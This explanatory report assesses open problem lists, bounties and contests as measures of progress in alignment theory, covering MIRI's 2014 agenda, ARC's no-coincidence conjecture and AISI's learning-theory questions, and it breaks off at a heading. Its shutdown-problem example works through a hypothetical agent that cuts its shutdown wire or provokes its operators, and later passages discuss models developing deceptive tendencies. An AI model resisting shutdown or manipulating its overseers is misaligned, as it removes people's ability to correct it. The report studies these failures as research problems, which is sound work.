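# Open problem lists and prizes as measures of progress in alignment theory

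## What alignment theory is and why its progress is hard to measure

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals people intend for them. Alignment theory is its mathematical and conceptual branch. Theorists produce definitions, theorems and arguments about what would keep a system, possibly one far more capable than its makers, pursuing its intended goal. Experimental researchers, by contrast, train and test the models that exist now. In one part of the theory, called agent foundations, researchers look for formal accounts of reasoning, decisions and goals in idealised agents. An agent here is a system that picks the action with the best expected score.

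The "shutdown problem" is a fair example of work in alignment theory. The task is to find a set of preferences that leads an agent to shut down when someone presses a button, without giving it a reason to cause or prevent the press. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) described the problem in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California.

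Suppose a system running a factory scores 100 points for a full day's output and 0 if it shuts down. Its operators will press the shutdown button with probability one half, and cutting the button's wire loses the system 1 point. Leaving the wire alone yields 50 points on average and cutting it yields 99, so the system cuts the wire. If the designers instead award 150 points for a shutdown, waiting yields 125 on average and provoking the operators into pressing the button yields close to 150, so the system provokes them. If the designers make the two scores exactly equal, the system gains nothing by interfering, but it also gains nothing by repairing a broken button or fitting one to a new system it builds. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* lists as one requirement for a solution that shutdown behaviour must carry over to subsystems and modified versions, and calls the problem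 "wide-open".

An experimenter would study shutdown differently, by placing an existing model in a simulated task, ordering it to stop a thousand times, and counting the refusals. The result is a percentage, which can be measured again for next year's model. A fixed set of tests that produces such a number is called a benchmark. In mathematics, for example, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested AI models on 68 unsolved problems from the collection associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 per problem. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Anyone can run a later model on the same problems with the same budget and compare the scores.

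Theorists lack a number of this kind largely because their questions concern behaviour that tests may not reveal. Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the worry with an experiment by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, who used a search program to design an oscillator. The program turned the tracks of a circuit board into a makeshift radio that amplified signals from nearby computers. It would not have found that solution in a simulation of only the parts that seemed relevant. For systems that could do great damage, Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask not only for testing but also for a precise statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why it can be expected to solve it. The explanation has to wait until the system exists, but work on the statement can start earlier, and their agenda is mostly an attempt to start it.

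### Why papers, citations and theorems say little

In a large science, counts of papers and citations give a rough idea of activity. Alignment theory is probably too small for that. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) put technical AI safety research at about 600 full-time equivalents. Its table assigns eight of them to three active agent-foundations groups and four more to the theoretical work of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research nonprofit. These are rough estimates based on team pages, LinkedIn profiles, published output and a final intuitive guess, and they would miss a theorist inside a university group or a large company's safety team. Even if the true number were several times higher, one organisation's plans could substantially change any count of papers. MIRI, with an estimated ten people, was the largest agent-foundations group in the table. The table gives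 2024 as the year MIRI's technical work closed and lists it from that year as an advocacy organisation. A drop in papers after 2024 would reflect that decision, regardless of progress on the problems.

Much of the work also appears on internet forums, chiefly LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where results are posted without peer review. One theorem shows how this affects a count of results. In April 2025 a group of researchers offered $500 for a proof about "natural latents", hidden variables that account for everything two observed variables have in common. For example, temperature might be the natural latent behind a fogged mirror and goose pimples. Once the temperature is known, neither observation helps to predict the other. This latent is "stochastic" because seeing the mirror does not reveal the exact temperature. The conjecture was that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists,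 a "deterministic" one also exists, which the observations do (approximately) determine, such as whether the air is cold enough to fog the mirror.

Four months later the same researchers posted their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, and closed the bounty. Readers congratulated them, and one called the result a meaningful step for the whole line of research. Then a step in the proof turned out to be invalid, and they could not repair it. They posted a new proof in August 2026. A count of proven theorems would have gone up, down and up again, and an outsider could not have learned from those changes how much the theorem matters for safe AI.

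That last difficulty remains even when every proof is right the first time. A theorem holds for objects that meet its assumptions, and real systems may not resemble those objects. For instance, MIRI studied agents that use formal proofs to reason about their successors, but granted that real agents were unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs. Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, wanted theorems that apply to the real world "even if through a long chain of approximations". Any of these approximations can fail, and the proof would not reveal the failure. It is unclear whether experiments would help. Altair was unsure what role they have in agent foundations, and thought that running some at that stage would do more to display scientific virtue than to help the research.

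Soares and Fallenstein used the history of chess to defend theory that has no immediate application. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere machine could play chess, since no move follows necessarily from the position. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, a search through the tree of possible moves. Nobody could build the full tree, but the idea gave engineers the concepts they needed to design and judge practical programs. An idealised theory can thus be indispensable even when it is useless as a design. This is a good argument for doing theory, but it makes progress harder to measure, because a result with no visible application this year may be a future foundation or a dead end, and the two look alike. Soares and Fallenstein accepted that early work might prove irrelevant, but judged that making no preparation would be the larger risk.

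Practitioners also find progress hard to measure. Altair expected even incremental results only "on the order of years", and a commenter under the post asked how anyone would know that they were making real progress. Another reader objected that demanding quick, legible results would push researchers toward whatever is easiest to see, and pointed out that Einstein was already puzzling over light at 16 but had nothing to show for it until about ten years later. This objection is stronger against yearly targets for individual researchers than against evaluating a whole field's results after a decade.

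### Lists, bounties and contests

A yardstick for progress is a fixed standard that someone sets before the work is done, so that others can later compare the output against it. Published problems and prizes are the closest thing alignment theory has to one.

A problem list is a published set of questions that its authors say should be answered for alignment to succeed. MIRI's 2014 agenda is the oldest considered here. Governments now publish them too. The list from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) includes a section on how learning theory could predict, detect or prevent the failures of a trained system.

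Problems on a list can be closed or open-ended. The statement of a closed problem specifies what counts as a solution. The 68 Erdős problems are closed in the strictest way, since a model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. With an open-ended problem, someone has to judge whether an answer is good enough. For example, the 2014 agenda asks what sort of reasoning could reflect the fact that an agent is incomplete and perhaps dangerously flawed. Many answers are possible, and the question includes no criterion for ranking them. Some of the agenda's more mathematical questions are also open-ended, because they ask for a "satisfactory" formalism without defining the word.

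A bounty is a payment promised to whoever solves one stated problem, such as the $500 for the theorem on natural latents. Bounties suit closed problems best, although that conjecture was itself partly imprecise, because it required a deterministic latent with a "comparable" degree of approximation, and people can disagree about what is comparable.

In a judged contest, a panel awards the prize based on its own opinion, with no formal test of success. Mowshowitz and Slepnev (2017) ran one called the AI Alignment Prize, which offered $5,000 for new ideas about alignment. They accepted blog posts of any length and told entrants that the judging would be subjective and that the researcher Paul Christiano, who funded the prize, would make the final decision. A judge can also reward work that was never entered. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) describes a fund for work on corrigibility,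 the readiness of an AI system to accept correction, whose organiser promised to watch the forums and reward good research after the fact.

A scored contest awards its prize based on a score that a program computes for each entry. One example is the White-Box Estimation Challenge, which ARC runs with the contest platform AIcrowd. Entrants receive the weights of a neural network and must predict its average behaviour within a fixed limit on computation. The entry with the smallest error wins.

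Some prizes combine a definite test with the organisers' judgment. ARC's contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of training a model to report what it knows even where people could not check the answer, had a fairly definite test for entries, but *Prizes for ELK proposals* warned that the rules "aren't fully precise" and left the awards to ARC's discretion. The White-Box Estimation Challenge has a judged part as well as a leaderboard, evidently because the organisers expected that the best score and the best idea might come from different people. Under ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines*, the judged part awards $30,000 over two phases to the methods that, in ARC's opinion, most improve understanding. ARC gives less weight there to entries that owe their score to finely tuned constants or opaque machine-written code.

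### Directing effort, recruiting people, measuring progress

People publish lists and prizes for several reasons, and a success at one of them is easy to mistake for a success at another.

MIRI listed open problems mainly to direct effort. On its web page for *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, MIRI hoped that the problems could "serve as a guide for researchers". Soares and Fallenstein chose topics that researchers could start on immediately, that few others were studying, that were relevant to alignment in particular, and that nobody could safely leave to AI systems. These are sensible criteria for telling a newcomer where to start, but they exclude problems that nobody yet knew how to begin, so answering half of the list's questions would not solve half of alignment. A guide should also change as its writers learn more. Altair keeps a loose collection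 of problems as a guide and expects it to change over time, which would make it useless for measuring progress.

Other organisers ran contests partly to recruit people. ARC said that a major purpose of its contest was to help people understand ELK well enough to start contributing, and that it was not trying to reward only ideas that were new to ARC. The amount it paid out is therefore a poor measure of how many new ideas the contest produced. *Announcing AI Alignment Awards* invited people with no experience of AI safety to enter two contests, with prizes of up to $100,000. The contests were meant to raise awareness of alignment research as well as to produce proposals.

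Measuring progress has rarely been the main aim of problem lists and prizes in alignment, but it was an explicit aim in mathematics, where the research organisation Epoch AI assembled a set of unsolved problems partly to track AI progress. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* explains that AI had produced impressive results, but nobody could tell how common such results were among problems of real interest. A set chosen in advance supplies the missing "denominator". Alignment theory may be moving in this direction. When ARC announced the White-Box Estimation Challenge, it wrote that progress on some of its core problems now looked possible by "hill-climbing on well-defined metrics", that is, by raising a score step by step. It described its earlier prizes as either more pedagogical or less central to its research.

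The rest of this report considers open problem lists and prizes only as measures of progress. A contest that brings ten able people into the field may be worth its cost and still leave no record of whether the field advanced.

### Timeline, 2014 to 2026

- 23 December 2014: MIRI releases its agenda, under the earlier title "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", with MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014).
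- 3 November 2017 to 20 January 2019: the AI Alignment Prize runs for four rounds, by the dates in LessWrong's index *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*.
- January to February 2022: ARC takes proposals for the ELK prize.
- 13 July 2023: the AI Alignment Awards end with a post by Akash (2023), *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest*.
- 21 April 2025: the $500 bounty on natural latents opens.
- 18 June 2026: the first main phase of the White-Box Estimation Challenge opens, as announced in AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).
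- August 2026: Adamczewski and Bloom's 68 Erdős problems are all still open as of this month, the reference date for their benchmark.
- End of September and mid-December 2026: the Corrigibility Research Fund schedules its two rounds of prizes.
- 17 October 2026: submissions close for the second phase of the White-Box Estimation Challenge, the deadline in AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026).

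## What a solved problem can and cannot show: the theory of measurement

Advances in alignment theory are hard to observe directly, so solutions to problems from published lists, which are easy to observe, have to serve as a measure. Psychologists face the same difficulty with intelligence, which they can only estimate from answers to test questions. They judge a test by its reliability (whether it gives the same result whoever marks it) and its validity (whether the result tracks what they want to know). A problem whose solution a computer can check is almost perfectly reliable, but that doesn't establish that solving it tracks progress in alignment theory.

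The step from "someone solved a listed problem" to "alignment theory advanced" needs four premises:

- The statement of the problem captures the real difficulty.
- The solution meets the intent of the statement as well as its wording.
- The problem was hard before anyone solved it.
- The list covers what matters for alignment.

### How the premises fail

A precise version of a problem can leave out what makes the problem hard. ARC has long wanted a precise version of the claim that very surprising facts about a mathematical object, such as a neural network, have an explanation in the object's structure. Its researchers first tried the claim on graphs (sets of points with lines between them), where the surprising fact was an unusually large number of triangles. One of them wrote in a comment under *A computational no-coincidence principle* that this version turned out to be true, but for a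 relatively uninteresting reason, because graphs were not a rich enough setting. If the triangle question had been on a problem list, someone could have marked it solved without learning anything about neural networks.

Other solutions fit a problem's wording but miss its intent. ARC wants to estimate a network's average output "mechanistically", which roughly means without assuming that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The word has no formal definition. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) explain that they had hoped to use finite cumulative squared error as a formal stand-in. Random sampling does not meet this criterion, because its squared error after t samples is proportional to 1/t, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. But quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly instead of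 randomly, often do meet it, and they are not mechanistic. A prize for any estimator with finite cumulative squared error could therefore have gone to the kind of method ARC was trying to replace.

A problem may also be open only because nobody has tried it. Few researchers outside MIRI were studying the topics on its 2014 list, so a problem's being open was weak evidence that it was hard. Bayes' rule shows how much difficulty matters. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a field advanced last year and that it did not. If researchers would solve an easy problem with probability 0.9 after an advance and 0.8 without one, a solution raises the observer's confidence in an advance from 50% to just 53%. For a hard problem, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.02, it would rise to 94%. These numbers are invented, but whoever publishes a list could write down similar estimates at the time.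 Making fair estimates is much harder once the solution is known. The estimates would also need revising as AI systems learn to solve closed problems.

A problem list can cover a research agenda unevenly, as ARC's own plans show. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) lists what ARC's hoped-for method of aligning a powerful AI would need, including estimators of a model's behaviour, tools for spotting structure as training adds it to the model, a way to handle real-world inputs, and a definition of the behaviour to aim for. Work on the estimators has produced many concrete technical problems, while the definition of good behaviour is, in Winer's view, the most neglected part of the agenda. A list of ARC's concrete problems would therefore consist largely of questions about estimators, and researchers could solve them all and still not know what to align the model to.

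An observer who is 80% sure of each premise, and who treats them as independent, should be only 41% sure that all four hold (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). In practice the premises can be partly true, and people can still learn something from a badly stated problem. It also matters which way the answer goes. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a version of the conjecture that Hilton and colleagues had worked on. The answer was disappointing, but it settled the question, so a tally of solved problems would have gone up by one.

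### Counting and weighting

Counting solved problems can overstate progress even when every solution is sound. Suppose a list has ten problems, and 100 points are divided among them according to their importance for alignment. Three problems get 40, 20, and 12 points, and the other seven get 4 each. If those seven are also the easiest, and researchers solve them first, they will have solved 70% of the problems but earned only 7 × 4 = 28% of the points.

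The obvious advice to weight the problems is hard to follow because nobody knows the weights, and modest errors in them change the measured progress considerably. The table compares three teams, each of which has solved a different part of the list.

| Problems solved | Share by count | Share by weight | Share if the top problem really weighs 20 | Share if the list omits a problem of weight 100 |
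|---|---|---|---|---|
| The seven small ones | 70% | 28% | 35% | 14% |
| The 20 and the 12 | 20% | 32% | 40% | 16% |
| The 40 | 10% | 40% | 25% | 20% |

Halving a single weight moves the team that solved the top problem from first place to last. Adding an omitted problem halves every score but doesn't change the order, so an incomplete list may still be useful for comparing teams, even though it badly overstates the field's progress.

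If every weight could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the seven small problems might be worth anything from 9% to 61% of the list. Those extremes require all the small weights to be wrong in one direction and all the large ones in the other. Independent errors would partly cancel across the seven small problems, but an error in the single largest weight would not, so most of the effort of setting weights should probably go into the one or two largest. Even small errors can reverse a close comparison. The team with seven small solutions overtakes the team that solved the problems weighted 20 and 12 if each small problem is worth more than about 4.6 instead of 4.

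Averaging over the uncertainty can hide it. An observer who gives even odds to the weights above and to equal weights of 10 each would report that the seven solutions make up 49% of the list, which is wrong on both views. Reporting both 28% and 70%, and explaining what the disagreement is about, would be more informative.

The people who work on a problem are best placed to judge how much it matters, but even they can be badly wrong. ARC spent around a person-year on the conjecture about squared error. Hilton and colleagues now think this was a strategic mistake, even given what they knew when they started.

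Weights also assume that the value of solutions adds up. Winer's ingredients are more like links in a chain, since an excellent estimator does little for alignment if nobody can say what behaviour to aim for. If all ten problems on the list were like this, seven solutions would yield nothing usable until someone solved the other three. They would still make it more likely that all ten will eventually be solved, but we can't calculate that probability from the percentage solved so far.

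### Four forms of Goodhart's law

So far nobody has tried to push up the count of solved problems. Once funders pay for solved problems, or groups cite them in grant applications, people will. Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it measures once people target it. Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at MIRI, distinguished four forms of the law in *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), a forum post that won money in the AI Alignment Prize.

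The regressional form comes from noise. A funder might rank fifty groups by the number of listed problems they solved and give next year's grant to the top one. That group is probably good, but it was probably also lucky, since luck helps to put a group on top. If a group's count is its true contribution plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, then its expected lead over the average in true contribution is its lead in the count multiplied by the fraction of the count's variance that comes from true contribution. If that fraction is one half, a group that solved ten more problems than average has an expected true contribution five above average. The funder has still picked the best candidate on the evidence, and has only overestimated how good it is.

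Extremal Goodhart concerns values far outside the range in which anyone checked the measure. In an ordinary year, theorists might solve two or three listed problems, each with a new idea. If they solve thirty, the cause is probably unusual, such as one trick that solves thirty variants of the same question. Dmitry Vaintrob and Aryan Bhatt provided a small example at ARC when they generalised the result on triangles to other polygons and to permanents, which are very hard to compute from a matrix. These generalisations would have been separate entries on a list.

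In the causal form, the measure and the goal rise together, but raising the measure does not advance the goal. A field that understands its subject well may solve many listed problems as a by-product. A funder who notices this might hire competition mathematicians to solve the listed problems. Even with everyone acting honestly, this would raise the count of solved problems without improving the field's understanding.

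Adversarial Goodhart, by contrast, requires somebody with a goal of their own. A group that earns money for each solution might lobby the people who write the list to include problems it has already half solved, or to split one problem into three. It might also search the wording for loopholes.

Luck and groups that write their own questions are separate problems, and the remedy for one does not fix the other. A funder can correct for luck by discounting the top scores. Freezing the list in advance and letting outsiders choose the problems protects against groups that write their own questions.

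### Dividing effort between listed and unlisted work

Even an honest researcher who solves genuine problems can leave the field worse off by chasing a prize, because doing so takes time from other research. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed the general case in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). An employer wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. Bonuses for what the employer can measure draw effort away from everything else, so the best contract may be a flat salary, even if the measurement is accurate. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores.

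A simplified version of their model, with a fixed amount of effort, shows when a prize does harm. A researcher spends a share x of the available effort on listed problems, for which there is a reward, and the remaining share y = 1 − x on conceptual work, for which there is none. Returns diminish, so the two activities produce outputs of √x and √y. For alignment as a whole, the result is worth

A√x + B√y,

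where A and B are the true values of a unit of each output. The researcher has private reasons, such as curiosity and professional pride, to value the two outputs at a and b instead. A prize adds p for each unit of listed output, so the researcher maximises

(a + p)√x + b√y.

At the maximum, moving a little effort from one activity to the other gains nothing. This requires (a + p)/√x = b/√y, or √x/√y = (a + p)/b. By the same calculation, the best division for alignment as a whole has √x/√y = A/B. Raising the prize therefore helps as long as (a + p)/b is below A/B, and does harm beyond that point. If a/b equals or exceeds A/B, any prize makes things worse.

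Suppose A = 3 and B = 4, and the researcher's own interests match these values exactly. Without a prize, the researcher spends 36% of their effort on listed problems, and the total value is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. A prize of p = 7/3 raises the share to 64%. Listed output rises by a third, from 0.6 to 0.8, but the total value falls by 4%, to 3 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.6 = 4.8. Anyone who tracked only the list would report a third more progress and miss the fall in total value.

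The same prize can increase total value when a researcher neglects the list. Without a prize, a researcher with a = 0 and b = 4 would ignore the listed problems, for a total value of 4. A prize of 3 raises the total to 5. Larger prizes overshoot, but the total does not drop below 4 until the prize exceeds about 13.7.

The main question is whether theorists left to themselves spend too much or too little time on problems that someone can state precisely. The evidence from the Alignment Research Center (ARC) points both ways. Hilton and colleagues had no prize to win, yet they spent a person-year on a formal problem that they now think they should have left to AI systems. Since the counterexample, ARC has put more effort into conceptual work and writing. But ARC's *Competing with sampling* credits most of what it describes as unusually fast conceptual and theoretical progress in 2025 to a more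 specific goal, outperforming random sampling. A concrete target may help a team that has been too vague and hurt one that is already concrete, as the model predicts.

The model leaves out the people a prize attracts. If they bring new effort, work on listed problems can grow without reducing other work. The model also treats the two activities as independent sources of value, which favors prizes. If solutions are worth little without the concepts that give them meaning, the total is closer to a product, √x × √y, and a prize that draws all effort to the list reduces the total to zero.

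### A closed statement: the no-coincidence conjecture

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) computational no-coincidence conjecture is among the most precisely stated problems in alignment theory. It builds on an idea from the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who proposed that whenever something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. If 11% of the digits of π were 3s, for example, one would expect an explanation, though perhaps not a proof. ARC's researchers believe, similarly, that when a trained neural network predicts its training data far better than a random network does, its internal structure must explain why. Some other researchers did not share this intuition, and the claim seemed difficult to debate because it was so informal. ARC therefore formulated a precise version in 2023, which Eric Neyman published in February 2025 in *A computational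 no-coincidence principle*.

The conjecture is about reversible circuits, which are arrangements of logic gates that never turn two different inputs into the same output. Let C be a reversible circuit that turns 3n bits into 3n bits. C has property P if no input that ends in n zeros produces an output that also ends in n zeros. The conjecture is that there exists a polynomial-time algorithm V which takes a circuit C and a string π and satisfies two conditions:

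- For every C with property P, there is a string π, of length polynomial in the size of C, such that V(C, π) = 1.
- For 99% of random reversible circuits C, there is no π such that V(C, π) = 1.

"Polynomial" means that the running time or length grows no faster than a fixed power of the circuit's size, which is the usual standard of feasibility in computer science. V is a verifier that accepts by outputting 1. The advice string π is a hint that can point out structure in the circuit. ARC suggests making a random circuit from n² layers of randomly wired three-bit gates, with each gate chosen at random from the 8! = 40,320 reversible operations on three bits.

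Property P serves as the outrageous coincidence. There are 2^(2n) inputs that end in n zeros. If the circuit scrambled its inputs perfectly at random, each of these would have a chance of about 2^(−n) of producing an output that also ends in n zeros, so the chance that none does would be about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, there are about a million such inputs, and we would expect 1,024 of them to produce such an output. The chance that none does would be roughly 1 in 10^445. Yet some circuits do have property P. For example, a circuit that flips every bit has it because inputs that end in zeros produce outputs that end in ones. The reason is obvious here, and ARC's researchers found that it was also obvious in small circuits with property P that they generated at random. They conjecture that there is always such a reason and that it always fits into a short hint.

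If the 99% figure were 100% (of the circuits without property P), the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. That would mean, roughly, that whenever a puzzle has no solution, there is a short proof of this that a computer can check quickly. Most complexity theorists, and ARC, think this is false. With 99%, the verifier's task is much easier. It only has to detect some structure that sets a circuit apart from random ones and might give it property P, without establishing that the circuit has the property. It may be wrong about some circuits, provided they are rare.

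The conjecture is useful as a measure of progress because the people who posed it said in advance what a negative answer would mean, which is rare for alignment problems. If it is false, ARC may lose faith in the idea that neural networks are explainable in its sense and turn to a new research direction. Alignment Research Center's *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* likewise notes that counterexamples to the general principle could be obstacles to its approach. Informed people also disagree about the answer, which makes it more likely that the problem is hard. Neyman, who had discussed the conjecture with several professors of theoretical computer science, commented under the post that many theorists think it is false.

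However, such precise wording is easy to get wrong. ARC's first version for circuits concerned those that output 1 on every input. It failed partly because a verifier could ignore the advice and try a few random inputs. A reader later pointed out a problem that would arise if the random circuits consisted only of Toffoli gates, a common type that flips one bit when two others are both 1. Such circuits always turn all zeros into all zeros, so none of them has property P. A verifier that rejects them all and accepts every other circuit would make the conjecture trivially true. ARC avoids this by choosing among all 40,320 operations. ARC has said that it is not committed to its formulation and would want to revise it if someone found another trivial solution. That is reasonable for a research group, but it means that the conjecture is not a completely fixed measure of progress.

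It is also doubtful that anyone could ever settle the conjecture. ARC suspects that the conjecture, if true, is independent of the standard axioms of mathematics, so nobody could prove it from them. ARC does think it realistic to find a particular verifier that probably works, but someone would then have to judge whether it probably does, which makes the closed problem partly open-ended. A disproof would also be hard to find. If NP = coNP, the conjecture is true (given that property P is as rare as it seems), so a disproof would also show that NP and coNP differ, a stronger claim than the famous P ≠ NP. A critic is more likely to offer a disproof that rests on some hardness assumption, and people would have to judge that assumption.

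ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason. For example, it might be true because of a verifier whose advice strings have no natural reading as explanations. ARC should therefore learn more from a disproof than from a proof, which is a problem for anyone who measures progress by counting proofs.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have proved or disproved the conjecture. A follow-up post, *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself. In June 2026 Winer still called the underlying principle one of the oldest parts of ARC's agenda, but admitted that ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", and added that continued failure to find good toy examples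 would be a huge red flag. The December 2026 counterexample concerns ARC's separate conjecture about squared error.

In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for neural networks that could replace circuits as the subject of the conjecture. They showed that very wide random networks have nearly independent outputs exactly when the activation function, the nonlinear step inside each neuron, averages to zero over normally distributed inputs. Tanh meets this condition, but the popular ReLU does not unless it is shifted. They then stated a version of the conjecture for tanh networks with n inputs and n outputs, but took no position on whether it is true. The surprising property in their version is that no input of 1s and −1s produces outputs that are all negative.

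This brings the statement closer to the systems that matter, although a random network is still very different from a trained one. But the wording again seems to contain a mistake. Each output is negative with probability one half, so a given input makes all n outputs negative with probability 2^(−n). There are 2^n inputs, so the expected number that do this is one, and the chance that none does is about 1/e, or 37%. That is too common to count as a coincidence, and no verifier could accept all of those networks while rejecting 99% of random networks. The conjecture as worded is therefore false, for a reason unrelated to explanations. Requiring only half of the outputs to be negative would probably fix it, since the expected number of such inputs would rise to 2^(n/2).

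### An open-ended entry from the Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, an AISI programme for outside researchers, states its problems very differently. One of its research areas is learning theory, the mathematical study of how systems generalise from data. AISI's *Learning Theory* divides it into topics including training dynamics, generalisation and inductive bias (a model's built-in preference for some solutions over others), scalable oversight (supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot judge efficiently), and worst-case robustness. Each topic has a summary, a paragraph on why it matters, and examples of subproblems, some established and some apparently new.

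In a typical subproblem under training dynamics, AISI asks whether researchers can map "the important parts" of the landscape of possible training outcomes. Identical networks can end up with different solutions. One training run memorises its data while another generalises, and some runs may produce deceptive tendencies. AISI divides this question into four: which large-scale variables distinguish the outcomes, which training conditions reliably select for each, whether anyone can monitor those variables efficiently enough to intervene early, and what means of control are available.

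In the psychologists' terms, this entry gives up reliability for validity. Its relevance to alignment is much clearer than that of whether certain circuits avoid strings of zeros. If theorists could forecast during training that a model was about to become deceptive, its developers could stop before it did any harm. Wording is also less of a problem, since nobody can claim credit for a trivial answer by exploiting a gap in the definition of "important". Partial answers count, and the question will keep its meaning even if the networks of 2030 look nothing like today's.

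This makes the measure considerably less reliable. Two experts could read the same paper and disagree on whether it maps the important parts of the landscape, and the same expert might apply a stricter standard in five years. Nothing would count as a failure, so a decade of modest papers could be mistaken for steady progress. And because AISI offers its subproblems only as examples, no one could calculate what share of all the subproblems has been solved.

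Some of AISI's other questions are less closed than they look. For instance, it asks whether theorists can derive an upper bound on how fast models forget safety constraints when developers continue to train them. As worded, any bound would answer the question, even one too loose to be useful. Another question is whether there is a certain kind of simplified model in which one can find, "in a nontrivial way", the contexts that would make an AI system behave maliciously. The quoted phrase rules out trivial answers, which ARC could exclude only by rewriting its conjecture several times, but someone still has to decide what counts as trivial.

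An evaluator could turn an entry like the one on training outcomes into a firmer test. Researchers would train a hundred networks, identical except for their random starting points, and theorists would predict a tenth of the way through training which ones will end up memorising their data. A program could score these predictions against those of a simple rule based on each network's error so far. The test would cover only one of AISI's four questions, and only for networks small enough to train a hundred times, so a high score would be little evidence that anyone could foresee deception in a large model.

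## The 2014 agent-foundations agenda, problem by problem

MIRI released its agenda almost twelve years ago, long enough to compare what it asked for with what researchers have produced. Soares and Fallenstein divided the agenda into six topics, with fourteen "technical problems" and one philosophical problem. Most of these are open-ended. The closest to a closed problem is whether anyone can specify a goal that switches on demand without giving the agent a reason to cause or prevent the switch.

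As described earlier, problems had to be tractable, uncrowded and focused on alignment. These three criteria affect what the list can measure. Soares and Fallenstein thought program verification (the mathematical checking of software) was crucial, but left it out because it already had an active community.

The agenda's focus was open to doubt from the start. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded to some people like general AI theory. They replied that developers might build a powerful system without understanding either, but would then have to rely on intuition to judge whether it was safe. They also said that progress on the problems seemed possible in the near future, but were less sure whether anyone could fully solve them.

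### Realistic world-models

In Ray Solomonoff's theory of learning, the learner is outside the world it studies. It treats every computer program as a hypothesis about its observations, gives more weight to shorter programs, and discards those that predict wrongly. A real AI system is a physical part of the world and much smaller than it, so it cannot store even one complete hypothesis. Soares and Fallenstein asked for a version of Solomonoff's problem that fits such a learner. This requires specifying which possible worlds contain the learner, which of them count as simple, and how to score its predictions.

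The 2014 agenda also includes the problem of how to identify what a goal refers to in whatever model the learner has built. Suppose the goal is to make diamond, defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the learner's model of physics describes quantum fields instead of atoms, someone has to say which parts of the model count as diamond.

The main result on the learner's place in the world came in 2015. When two agents try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano removed this loop with a "reflective oracle", an idealised device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle, and answers at random where a definite answer would create a paradox. In MIRI's review of 2015, Malo Bourgon called the oracles a step in the right direction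 because they need no special boundary between an agent and its environment. The oracles also solved the old game theory problem of giving players beliefs broad enough to include one another's true strategies.

However, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) pointed out in *Embedded Agency* that agents using these oracles need unlimited computing power. The result puts the agent inside the world without making it smaller than the world. There was less progress on locating the objects of a goal. MIRI had a solution for a limited class of models, and Demski and Garrabrant still listed the problem as open. The theorem on natural latents that its authors proved again in August 2026 is relevant because it concerns hidden variables that quite different models of the same data might share.

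### Decision theory

Soares and Fallenstein asked for a procedure that always identifies the best action available to an agent. The obvious method is to work out what would happen after each action and pick the action with the best outcome. This is hard to define when the agent is itself a fixed program, because the program will take only one of the actions, and it is unclear what "would happen" if it took a different one. Theorists call this kind of hypothetical a logical counterfactual.

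Demski and Garrabrant illustrated the difficulty with an agent that has to choose between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. The agent knows its own program and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 earns more, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. One statement it could try to prove is "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0". If a proof existed, the agent would find it and take the $5. The first half of the statement would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So a proof of the statement would make it true, and the agent can prove this. By Löb's theorem, any statement with this property has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it and takes the $5.

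MIRI did a good deal of work on decisions without resolving this problem. Its researchers developed functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were setting its algorithm's output everywhere the algorithm runs. Such an agent cooperates with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma, where an agent using standard causal reasoning would betray the copy. But applying the theory in general requires knowing what else would change if the algorithm's output changed, which is again a logical counterfactual. Andrew Critch proved that programs with limited resources can cooperate safely in a single prisoner's dilemma if they can read each other's code. Scott Garrabrant conjectured a link between counterfactuals and the lengths of proofs, but Sam Eisenstat refuted both the original conjecture and a revised version.

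### Logical uncertainty and the 2016 criterion

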